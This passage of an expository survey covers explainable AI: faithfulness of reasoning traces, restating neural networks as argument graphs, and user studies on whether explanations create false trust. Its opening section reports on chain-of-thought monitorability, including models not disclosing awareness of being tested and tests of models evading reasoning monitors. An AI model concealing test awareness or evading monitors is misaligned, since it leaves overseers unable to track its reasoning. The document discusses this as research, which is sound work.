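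In the school mathematics problems, Gemma usually reached the right answer without commenting on the error. Correcting the trace in such cases would be pointless, because the answer doesn't depend on it. On the hard tasks, the trace does affect the answer, but it may still omit other influences. Jia and Mu make the same distinction.

Text in a reasoning trace can also strongly affect answers outside mathematics. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on requests where more than 99% of answers normally included a particular element. Inserting a hint against that element into the trace lowered its frequency by 73 to 92 percentage points.

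Models can also do useful computation that leaves no readable trace. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had models write the numbers from 1 to 100 before answering. The numbers are irrelevant to the question, but writing them gives the network more steps in which to compute. On one task, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash from 51.0% to 61.7%, and many other leading models improved. Similar hidden computation can influence a base score, since the model may write only the score.

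An incomplete reasoning trace can still help people detect misconduct if it reveals enough of what they are looking for. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers. But this advantage may not last. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always say so when it is aware of being tested or graded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning. OpenAI adds that the evidence so far comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security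 and safety restrictions.

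## Restating an existing neural network as arguments

Many of the neural networks that assess loans or diagnose diseases output decisions without reasons. A bank or hospital may want to keep such a network and still have each decision set out as arguments for and against. One way to do this is to translate the network's arithmetic into an argument graph.

### Neurons as arguments

Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that this translation can be exact for a feed-forward network, in which information passes through layers of units called neurons in one direction only. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. It converts the total, z, into an output between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

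φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

| In the network | In the argument graph |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Argument |
| Connection with a positive weight | Support |
| Connection with a negative weight | Attack |
| Bias b | Base score φ(b) |
| Output | Final strength |

Suppose a hospital's network predicts whether patients will benefit from drug X. One of its neurons has two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For one patient, the severity of the condition is 0.6 and has a weight of 2, and kidney damage is 0.7 and has a weight of −3. The neuron's bias is 0.5.

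1. The base score is φ(0.5) = 0.62.
2. Severity supports the argument with 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and kidney damage attacks it with 3 × 0.7 = 2.1.
3. The final strength is φ(0.5 + 1.2 − 2.1) = φ(−0.4) = 0.40.

With kidney damage of only 0.3, the final strength would be 0.69.

Each input adds to or subtracts from the log-odds, as Good's weights of evidence do. Weights on the arrows also remove the limit on how much one argument can count. For example, an argument of strength 1 with a weight of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. But training adjusted these weights to make the network's outputs accurate, and they need not match any likelihood ratio.

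Potyka checked this arithmetic against fourteen conditions that researchers had proposed for weighing rules. For example, adding an attacker should never strengthen an argument, and an attacker and a supporter of equal strength should cancel out. The network's arithmetic meets all fourteen, except that a base score of exactly 0 or 1 can never change. DF-QuAD does worse, because an argument with an attacker and a supporter that both have full strength stays at its base score, regardless of any other attackers or supporters. Since the conditions concern only how strengths affect each other, they show that a neuron's arithmetic is a reasonable weighing rule but don't show that its inputs are reasons.

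The base score also fits neural networks poorly. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, object that a network has no prior judgement of an argument's strength, since its weights start out random. Training then adjusts the bias and the weights together.

### Why the exact graph is hard to read

One of the networks that Kim and Lee used to classify breast tumours has 20 hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 100 neurons each. Its exact graph has 2,000 hidden arguments and 190,000 arrows between them. The inputs have names, such as "kidney damage" in the drug X network, but a hidden neuron has only a position and some numbers, so a doctor could read that argument 1,204 attacks argument 1,377 without learning anything about the patient.

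Potyka acknowledges that such networks remain hard to understand because they are large and dense. Gould and Toni (2026) add in *Deep Arguing* that restating a network as arguments does not give its hidden neurons meaningful concepts. Potyka sees more promise in starting with a small graph of readable arguments, translating it into a network, and letting training set the base scores and weights.

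The size of the graph remains a problem even when every argument is readable. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) describes a method whose arguments are patterns of words found in a text. It warns that lay users may find the whole graph too complicated and may not know what attack and support mean. The method therefore shows them only the few strongest supporting arguments, or supporting and attacking arguments, with the words that match each pattern.

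### Merging similar neurons

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni proposed a remedy in *SpArX* (2023), short for "sparse argumentative explanations". Their program runs examples through the network and groups neurons in the same layer that give similar outputs. It merges each group into one neuron and translates the smaller network into an argument graph.

In Kim and Lee's version, the merged neuron's bias and incoming weights are the averages of those in the group, and its outgoing weights are the sums. Suppose two neurons output 0.8 and 0.6 for a patient and feed the same later neuron with weights of 1 and 2. Together they contribute 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0. The merged neuron outputs about 0.71 with a weight of 3, so it contributes 2.13. Merging would change nothing if the two neurons always gave the same output.

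Researchers measure the loss in two ways:

- Input-output unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the original network and those of the smaller one.
- Structural unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between each hidden neuron's output and that of the merged neuron that replaces it. In the example, this is 0.09² + 0.11², or about 0.02.

To explain a single decision, the program can give more weight to examples similar to the case being decided. The structural measure addresses part of Rudin's objection to imitations, because a merged graph gets a low structural score only if it matches the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

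Errors can still build up from layer to layer because the original method groups the neurons in every layer by their outputs in the full network, although the later layers of the merged network receive slightly different inputs. Kim and Lee instead merge one layer and run the examples through the result before grouping the next layer. For the network with 20 hidden layers, this lowered input-output unfaithfulness from 0.0131 to 0.0104 and structural unfaithfulness from 0.4342 to 0.4084, so most of the structural loss remained. Neither figure measures how often the graph would give a doctor a misleading account of a decision.

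Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering that question in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*. They scored how much each argument and each arrow influenced the output before and after merging. To compare the two sets of scores, they averaged the original scores within each merged group. The table shows how many of the ten most influential arguments or arrows stayed in the top ten when merging removed 20% or 80% of the hidden neurons.

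| Data | Arguments, 20% removed | Arguments, 80% removed | Arrows, 20% removed | Arrows, 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 58% | 73% | 28% | 39% |
| Diabetes | 82% | 59% | 25% | 49% |
| Breast cancer | 78% | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| COMPAS | 88% | 60% | 31% | 62% |

Even light merging preserved the arrows poorly. The higher figures after heavy merging may be partly luck, because ten arrows chosen at random from a graph with only twenty would include, on average, half of the true top ten. The comparison between arguments and arrows is also rough because the networks differed in size. Scoring arrows takes so much computing that Peacock and colleagues did it only for networks with 2 to 10 neurons per layer, while the networks for the argument scores had 10 to 100.

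If the pattern holds, a merged graph shows fairly well which groups of neurons mattered, but does not reliably show how they affected each other. This is a serious weakness, because an argument graph without reliable arrows is little more than a ranked list of factors.

Peacock and colleagues also searched for new arrow weights that would give an output of the small graph a chosen strength, then spread those weights evenly over the full network. The full network reached the chosen strength in only 2% to 21% of cases, though it moved closer in at least 80%. They suspect it usually missed because they spread the weights evenly. Still, a user who finds a change that would reverse the small graph's decision can't assume it would reverse the network's.

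### Using pictures and past cases as arguments

Merging reduces the number of arguments but doesn't make clear what each one means. A user can look at which inputs most affect a group of neurons, but in an image those inputs are single pixels. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025) extended SpArX to images in *ProtoArgNet* by building arguments from prototypes, which are small patches of training pictures, such as a bird's beak. In one example, they coloured the tail of a Baird's sparrow black. The head supports the class "Baird's sparrow" because it looks like the heads in the training pictures, and the black tail attacks that class.

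ProtoArgNet identified 85.4% of birds correctly in a standard test, compared with 83.6% for the best earlier prototype method. A harder test used grids of shapes in which the answer depended on the relative positions of a triangle and a circle. ProtoArgNet scored 99.8%, while the earlier methods were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Its accuracy held until merging had removed 93% of the hidden units, but accuracy does not measure whether the explanations stayed the same.

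A hospital could not apply ProtoArgNet to a network it already had, because the readable parts come from training a new one. ProtoArgNet also relies on a large conventional image network to compute how similar a patch is to part of the new picture. A radiologist can see which region of a brain scan supported a diagnosis, but not why the image network scored that region as similar to a known tumour.

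Gould and Toni's system, also a new network, uses whole training cases as arguments. Cases can support others with the same label and attack those with different labels. A new case attacks the past cases that are irrelevant to it, which weakens their influence, and the system chooses the class whose argument is strongest. In a bank, the arguments would be earlier loan applications that a person could read. But a neural network sets how strongly one application attacks another, so an applicant could see that an old refusal had counted against them without learning which of its details mattered.

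### Weighing groups of inputs

*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) uses Good's weight of evidence, rather than the hidden neurons, to state how far each group of inputs favours one class over another. The groups can be readable ones, such as "blood tests" and "symptoms". The method was inspired by research on how people explain things to each other.

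Suppose a network decides whether patients have a disease that affects one person in a hundred. The starting odds are about −20 decibans. A patient's blood tests add 13 decibans and the symptoms add another 5, so the total is −2 and the probability of disease is 39%. The network classes the patient as healthy, although both groups of evidence favour the disease. A reader who overlooks how rare the disease is will think the explanation contradicts the decision.

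*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), which develops the method further, reports a qualitative study with people who work in machine learning. They could use the explanations, but some struggled with the starting probabilities of the classes. Patients and loan applicants would probably struggle more.

The method also needs information that an ordinary classifier doesn't supply. A network gives the probability of a class from all the inputs together, but crediting the blood tests separately requires an estimate of how common such results are within each class. The explanation therefore depends partly on those estimates, and an input the network doesn't use can receive weight because it tends to accompany one it does use.

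### Right answers without the right rules

A network's reasons are easiest to check when the correct ones are known in advance. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) trained networks on artificial cases generated from known legal rules. The networks reached high accuracy without learning all the rules.

A network can be highly accurate even if it ignores one of the conditions for a decision. Suppose applicants must meet six conditions to receive a benefit. Half of them are eligible, and the rest are spread evenly over the 63 possible combinations of failed conditions. A network that checks only the first five conditions is wrong only about applicants who fail just the sixth. They make up one of the 63 combinations, or 0.8% of all cases, so the network is right 99.2% of the time. On a test containing only such applicants, it would be wrong every time.

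Steging, Renooij and Verheij used this kind of test, with cases designed to isolate particular rules, much as programmers test each part of a program separately. They also found that training cases tailored to the gaps could improve what the networks learned. Both steps require knowing the rules, which is realistic for a statute but not for most medical diagnoses.

An exact argument graph of the benefit network could reveal the fault. In the graph, the sixth condition would have no effect on the verdict, and a lawyer who compared the graph with the statute might notice.

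The explanation of a single decision would usually hide the network's failure to apply the sixth condition. If an applicant fails the second, fourth and sixth conditions, the graph shows attacks from the second and fourth. Both caused the refusal and are good legal reasons for it. If another applicant fails only the sixth, the network wrongly approves the benefit, and the graph shows five true supporting arguments, leaving the reader to notice that one is missing.

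Weight of evidence could hide the fault even better. One in 64 of the applicants the network approves fails the sixth condition, compared with half of those it refuses, because people who fail one condition often fail others. If the explainer evaluates the sixth condition first, failing it favours refusal by a ratio of 32 to 1, or 15 decibans, although the network does not use that condition. Failing it adds no weight if the explainer evaluates it after the other five. A lawyer who saw only the first explanation would conclude that the network had learned the rule.

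### Reading the neurons themselves

An exact graph would be far more useful if each hidden neuron had a readable meaning. Many researchers doubted this because some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so they turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's internal activity in units that are easier to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's own neurons describe its computation as sparsely as those units do, and used the neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given output.

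Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), examining each neuron's positive and negative outputs, or "poles", separately. The main estimate, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), is that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The new figure is about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). Mowshowitz warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

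One well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to the neuron detecting pointed, V-shaped outlines, which also occur in foxes' faces and flames. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) likewise found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. The definition matters for argument graphs because a label broad enough to cover everything a neuron responds to may be too vague to use in an argument. Nanda also worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning could have a different role in combination with others. An argument graph shows which neurons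 act together, but merging neurons damages that information.

Besides feed-forward layers, language models have a mechanism called attention, which moves information between words. Potyka's translation doesn't cover attention, so the graph would leave out part of the computation even if someone labelled every neuron.

Even a complete graph with accurate labels would show causes, which may not be good reasons. Suppose a neuron in the bank's network responds to postcodes with many past defaults and attacks the claim that the applicant will repay. Toulmin would ask for the warrant for the step from the postcode to this applicant. The graph has only a negative weight, which measures how strongly the network connects the two but not whether that connection is justified.

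In the drug X network, by contrast, a neuron for kidney damage that attacks the prediction of benefit would be a cause that a doctor could also recognise as a good reason, because the doctor knows how kidneys clear drugs. Many neurons would not be recognisable as good reasons. Cammarata describes one in a language model that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". Its meaning is clear enough, but by itself it isn't a reason for or against any claim.

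## Testing whether people accept the explanation for good grounds

A doctor who reads that kidney disease counts against drug X will recognise a good reason, and may accept the system's verdict because of it. But the doctor might have accepted a wrong verdict just as readily if the reason had sounded as good. Only experiments can show whether explanations help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and many published experiments don't measure this.

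### Liking, agreeing and telling right from wrong

Some studies ask people whether an explanation was clear, satisfying or helpful, and others count how often people accept the system's answer. An explanation can do well on both measures and still leave people as ready to accept a wrong answer as a right one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

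To test whether an explanation informs people, researchers must use answers they know are right or wrong and count how often people accept each kind. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because it can rise even when people get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a system gives verdicts on drug X for 100 patients and gets 70 right. Doctors who see only the verdicts accept 60% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises both figures to 80%. The doctors' overall accuracy then rises from 54% to 62%, because most of the verdicts are right and the doctors accept more of them.

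| | Verdict alone | With the persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 42 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Doctors' judgements that are correct | 42 + 12 = 54% | 56 + 6 = 62% |
| False trust | 18 of 60 = 30% | 24 of 80 = 30% |

The doctors' judgements became more accurate, although the explanation did not help them tell which of the system's verdicts were right. They agreed more often with a system that is usually right. If the system had been right only half the time, their accuracy would have been 50% with or without the explanation.

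False trust is the share of the answers a person accepts that are wrong. It stays at 30% here, the same as the system's error rate, because the doctors were equally likely to accept right and wrong verdicts. But a doctor who accepts only one verdict, which happens to be right, has a false trust of zero despite rejecting 69 other right verdicts. False trust also rises with the system's error rate, so figures from different experiments are hard to compare.

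### Arguments for and against an exam answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested explanations on people who mostly could not check the answers themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI had answered four of the eight correctly, so a participant who agreed with every answer would score only 50%. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents each time they were right.

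The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only an answer from the model DeepSeek-R1. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw the answer with a summary of that trace. The other two groups saw text that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written after the answer. One of these groups read an argument that the answer was correct, and the other read reasons why it might or might not be correct.

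| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided case | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

(The published accuracies differ by up to 1.3 points from what the acceptance rates imply.)

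People who read both sides rejected 53.1% of the wrong answers and were the only group to reject more than half. Those who read the reasoning trace rejected 46.0%, and those who read the one-sided case rejected 42.0%.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer accepted right answers 6 points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 16 points with a one-sided case and 21 points with either a reasoning trace or two-sided arguments. By this measure, the trace helped people as much as the two-sided arguments did. Palod and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than these figures support. They say that traces and one-sided cases are persuasive without being informative, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was also highest in the group that saw no explanation, which they attribute to the participants' limited knowledge.

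The two-sided arguments mainly made people more cautious than the trace did, and the value of caution depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, readers of the trace would have judged about 72% of the answers correctly and readers of the two-sided arguments about 66%. Someone who accepted every answer would have judged 90% correctly. Two-sided arguments make most sense where errors are frequent, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

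The groups were also small. The percentages for the answer alone and for the two-sided arguments each correspond to 96 right and 96 wrong answers. Each group accepted 110 answers, of which 52 were wrong in the group that saw the answer alone and 45 in the group that saw both sides. A difference of seven wrong answers could easily be luck, especially as each group's answers came from so few people, and Palod and colleagues give no significance tests.

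The results also varied with how well people knew the material, which gives some reason to doubt a general rule, though these groups are even smaller. Among people who thought they could solve a problem with more time, those who read both sides judged 64.0% of the answers correctly, against 47.4% for those who saw only the answer. Among people who said they couldn't solve it, those who read the trace did slightly better than those who read both sides (58.9% against 56.7%). People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation (80.0%) and worst with both sides (61.5%).

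One of the problems suggests why arguments on both sides could confuse someone who knows the answer. The AI had worked out an integral correctly, but the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step, without showing that the AI had made any of them. The model was prompted to give reasons on both sides, so it produced some against a correct answer. Freedman and colleagues' 2024 system has the same drawback because it requires one argument per side.

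People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. People said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83.0% of the one-sided cases, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided cases, and it had no part in reaching the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were right, compared with 66.7% when they didn't find it helpful.

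The experiment tests whether reading arguments for both sides helps a person judge an answer. It does not test an argument system in which a rule computes the verdict. The arguments had no scores, and the model wrote them after the answer, so they cannot have caused it. Palod and colleagues compare their design with one in a 2024 paper by Chenglei Si and colleagues, whose title already stated the main worry, that language models help people verify what is true "except when they are convincingly wrong".

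### Explanations next to data and evidence

The exam candidates had little to go on except the AI's text, but in many real decisions people also have the facts of the case. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts, such as the student's absences and weekly hours of study, together with GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw nothing else. The others also read an explanation the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

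The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who read neutral explanations followed the prediction significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing, and it also made them slower to decide.

More agreement with a model that was right about 70% of the time should have raised accuracy a little, as in the drug X example. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason after seeing the results. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. So the explanations seem to have weakened a judgement that people were already making fairly well from the table. Because this analysis was not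 planned in advance, the pattern needs confirming in a new experiment.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to each assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and they could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

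| What people read | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People used both right and wrong verdicts slightly more often when the verdict was explained (by 3.3 and 4.0 points, respectively), and slightly less often when the certainty was explained. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations cause people to rely on wrong verdicts, or that they help.

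Warren and colleagues argue that the result was due to the documents. Participants named them as a basis for their decision more often than anything else, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside pages, few people clicked on them. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The documents showed that this claim distorted a quotation. The quotation's author had said this only of badly placed windmills, and had added that one on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. A reader of that passage can judge the claim without trusting the model.

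This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it directly because every group had the documents. The result also suggests that explanations can lead people to read less of the evidence. Among people who read only the restatement, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that read explanations. Reading an explanation instead of the evidence is convenient, but risky if the explanation is inaccurate. Some participants used the explanations and documents together, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

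Access to documents doesn't guarantee good judgement. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess from each document's style how reliable it was. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, much as the language models in Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats gave weight to impossibly precise figures.

### When an explanation can help at all

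The mixed results are less surprising once we consider what an explanation could add. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to measure this. It treats an explanation as a piece of information whose value is how much it improves a particular decision.

Suppose 40 of 100 patients have kidney disease. Drug X would help 54 of the 60 patients without the disease but only 10 of the 40 with it. A doctor who knows these figures but nothing about individual patients does best by prescribing the drug to everyone, which is the right decision for 64 patients. A doctor who also has each patient's kidney test can prescribe it only to patients without the disease. That is the right decision for 84 patients, because the drug helps 54 of those who get it and would not have helped 30 of those who don't. The test results therefore allow up to 20 more correct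 decisions.

Now suppose the system works out an explanation from the patient's file and its own prediction, and the doctor has both. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner. If R stands for the best average result that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

R(file, prediction, explanation) = R(file, prediction)

The system computed the explanation from the patient's file and the prediction, so the explanation can't add any information about the patient. An ideal reasoner would already have drawn every useful conclusion from both.

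Real doctors overlook things, and one who misses the kidney disease in half of the patients who have it will be right about 54 patients without the disease, 15 of the 20 whose disease they notice, and 5 of the 20 whose disease they miss, for a total of 74. An explanation that draws attention to the kidney test could raise the total to 84, but it would not help a colleague who checks the kidneys every time. An explanation can therefore help only if it gives the person information they lack or leads them to use information they have neglected. A retrieved trial report that the doctor has never seen could do the first, while an argument that merely restates the patient's file can do only the second.

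Guo and colleagues applied this test to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews and, without help, did little better than they could have done by ignoring the text. The reviews contained plenty of information that people were not using, and explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, which most readers can do unaided. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements did not already reflect, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Researchers could have predicted this failure by first testing a few people without explanations and measuring how much room they had to improve.

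In the hotel review study, highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised people's accuracy at spotting fake reviews by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights don't indicate whether a review is fake, so much of the gain may have come from something else, such as closer reading. A study that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of having one at all, so it also needs a group that sees a meaningless explanation.

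The same reasoning helps explain the other experiments. Everyone in Marusich and colleagues' study could see the table of facts, so an explanation based on it could at most point to something people had missed. In the exam study, each question contained everything needed to solve it, but most participants could not use that information. This left much room for improvement, yet the best explanations raised accuracy by less than 7 points over the answer alone. The explanations contained worked solutions, or possible objections to them, but many participants presumably couldn't tell which steps were sound.

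Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld, who hold that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's recommendation. A warning that the system often errs on patients with kidney disease does not let a doctor verify the recommendation for a particular patient, but it may still improve the decision by leading the doctor to rely more on their own examination.

An explanation's faithfulness affects the result of the decision-theoretic test only if it matters to the decision. Faithfulness matters to a loan applicant deciding whether to contest a refusal, but much less to a doctor who can judge an argument about a drug on its merits. So researchers have to say which decision the explanation is supposed to improve before they run a test.

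### How few studies test argument graphs

Very few user studies involve argument graphs, and most of those measure what people like or how well they think they understand the system. *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2020) reports a small study of film recommendations with 75 people. The system might predict that a user would like *Breakfast at Tiffany's* because the user had liked *My Fair Lady*, which also stars Audrey Hepburn. In the graph, *My Fair Lady* supports Hepburn, and Hepburn supports *Breakfast at Tiffany's*. Users never saw the graph, but received an explanation drawn from it as a table, a short text or a dialogue.

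After the explanation, many more people could pick out the correct description of how the system worked from a list of nine options. Their trust in the recommendations also rose. But the researchers explained a prediction only if the user had disagreed with it, as 51 people had, so trust rose just after the system had misjudged their taste. The increase may have been reasonable, because people now understood the system better, but the study didn't test whether they became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

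Later work on recommendations continued to focus on users' preferences. *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2021) found that users generally wanted more information, though their tastes varied. *Effects of Argumentative Explanation Types on the Perception of Review-Based Recommendations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra, Donkers and Ziegler, 2020) found that people preferred explanations giving the percentages of other users who held each opinion over those with only a brief summary of opinions.

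Other studies examine how people reason about arguments when there is no AI decision to explain. In *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), 61 students read conflicting reports about buried treasure from islanders who called each other untrustworthy, and marked each report "accept", "undecided" or "reject". *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) looks at which statements in a dialogue people see as supporting or attacking each other. This matters for explanation because a reader who sees different links from those in the graph will also expect a different verdict.

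The best evidence on graphs comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*. They had GPT-5.4 set out its reasoning as a graph of premises, intermediate conclusions, supports and objections. About half of the 204 participants saw the graph, and the rest saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. Some worked on verbal logic puzzles, such as finding the only time a person could have gone to the park, given where witnesses saw them that day. Others worked on visual puzzles in which they chose the picture that completes a pattern. Everyone answered 15 questions, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's reasoning, which reached the wrong answer on five of them.

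| Effect of the graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Following the AI when it was wrong | 14.4 points lower | No significant difference |
| Replacing the AI's wrong answer with the right one | 12.7 points higher | 23.3 points lower |
| Rejecting the AI when it was right | No significant difference | 18.6 points higher |
| Satisfaction, on a seven-point scale | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

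On the verbal puzzles, the graph helped only on the hard questions, where people who had it followed wrong reasoning 19.9 points less often. It seems to have made a faulty step easier to find. It was also tiring to read, and people who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from it. On the visual puzzles, people with the graph took 28 seconds per question instead of 37 and made worse decisions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a graph of statements about a picture is hard to check against the picture, although breaking the pattern into parts made people feel that they understood.

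In both kinds of puzzle, people preferred the format that worked less well for them. Most research on recommendations has compared explanations by asking users which they like, and this result is a strong reason not to choose explanations that way. The case for drug X is mostly verbal, so a graph may suit it. A graph about a brain scan might do harm unless it showed the doctor where on the scan to look.

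There are two reasons to be cautious about the good result. First, when Wang and colleagues checked the graphs before the experiment, they produced the faulty ones by making the model argue for a randomly chosen wrong answer, and half of those contained a conclusion that didn't follow. If the faulty graphs in the experiment were of the same kind, their errors may have been easier to spot than the ones a model makes when it is trying to be right. Second, anyone with patience can check the steps in a logic puzzle, but a score of 0.7 for the argument about kidney disease can't be checked that way, and the graphs in the experiment had no scores or weighing rule.

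No published experiment appears to have shown people the scored argument graph that produced a verdict and measured whether they accepted fewer wrong verdicts. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, and it could use the claims on which Freedman and colleagues tested their system. One group could see only the verdict, a second the full argument trace, and a third the same arguments with the scores shuffled. If the third group accepted no more wrong verdicts than the second, that would suggest the scores were not helping people judge the verdicts.

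## Letting people challenge and correct a decision

A doctor who disagrees with an argument trace can change a score, add an argument or remove one, and the weighing rule then recomputes the verdict. A decision is contestable if challenging one step has a predictable effect on the result. Free text isn't contestable in this sense. A doctor can tell a chatbot that the patient's kidneys are fine, but Freedman and colleagues point out that prompting a language model doesn't guarantee the intended effect.

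Models often don't follow directions about how to reason. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) reports that open reasoning models complied with such instructions in fewer than 25% of the traces in one test. Intervening inside the model can work better. In *VERS* (2026), researchers edited a written description of a model's internal state and converted the edit into a small change to that state. At points where the model rarely expressed doubt, an edit that added doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. With a random change of the same size, the share was 6.5%. The edits therefore had an effect, but most of the next paragraphs still didn't begin with doubt.

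### Correcting the drug X decision

In the drug X case, the trial supports the claim with 0.6 and the kidney disease attacks it with 0.7. The claim ends at 0.45, so the system rejects the drug. Then a new test shows that the patient's kidneys work normally. The doctor adds this result as an attack on the kidney argument, with a score of 0.9, and DF-QuAD recomputes the graph:

1. The kidney argument falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.07.
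2. The trial now leads by 0.6 − 0.07 = 0.53.
3. The claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.765, or about 0.77, and the system accepts it.

The doctor could have made other changes to the same graph.

| Change | Kidney argument | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Add the test result as an attack, at 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Lower the kidney argument's base score to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Remove the kidney argument | None | 0.80 |
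| Add a vague doubt about the diagnosis as an attack, at 0.15 | 0.595 | 0.503 |

Adding the test result has an advantage over removing the kidney argument, because a colleague who reads the trace later can see both the original worry and why it was set aside. The last row shows that even a weak doubt, with a score of 0.15, can reverse a close decision and get the drug accepted.

The size of the effect also depends on the weighing rule. The quadratic energy rule limits how much a single attacking argument can weaken another, so the test result lowers the kidney argument only to 0.39. The claim then reaches 0.52, just enough for the system to accept it.

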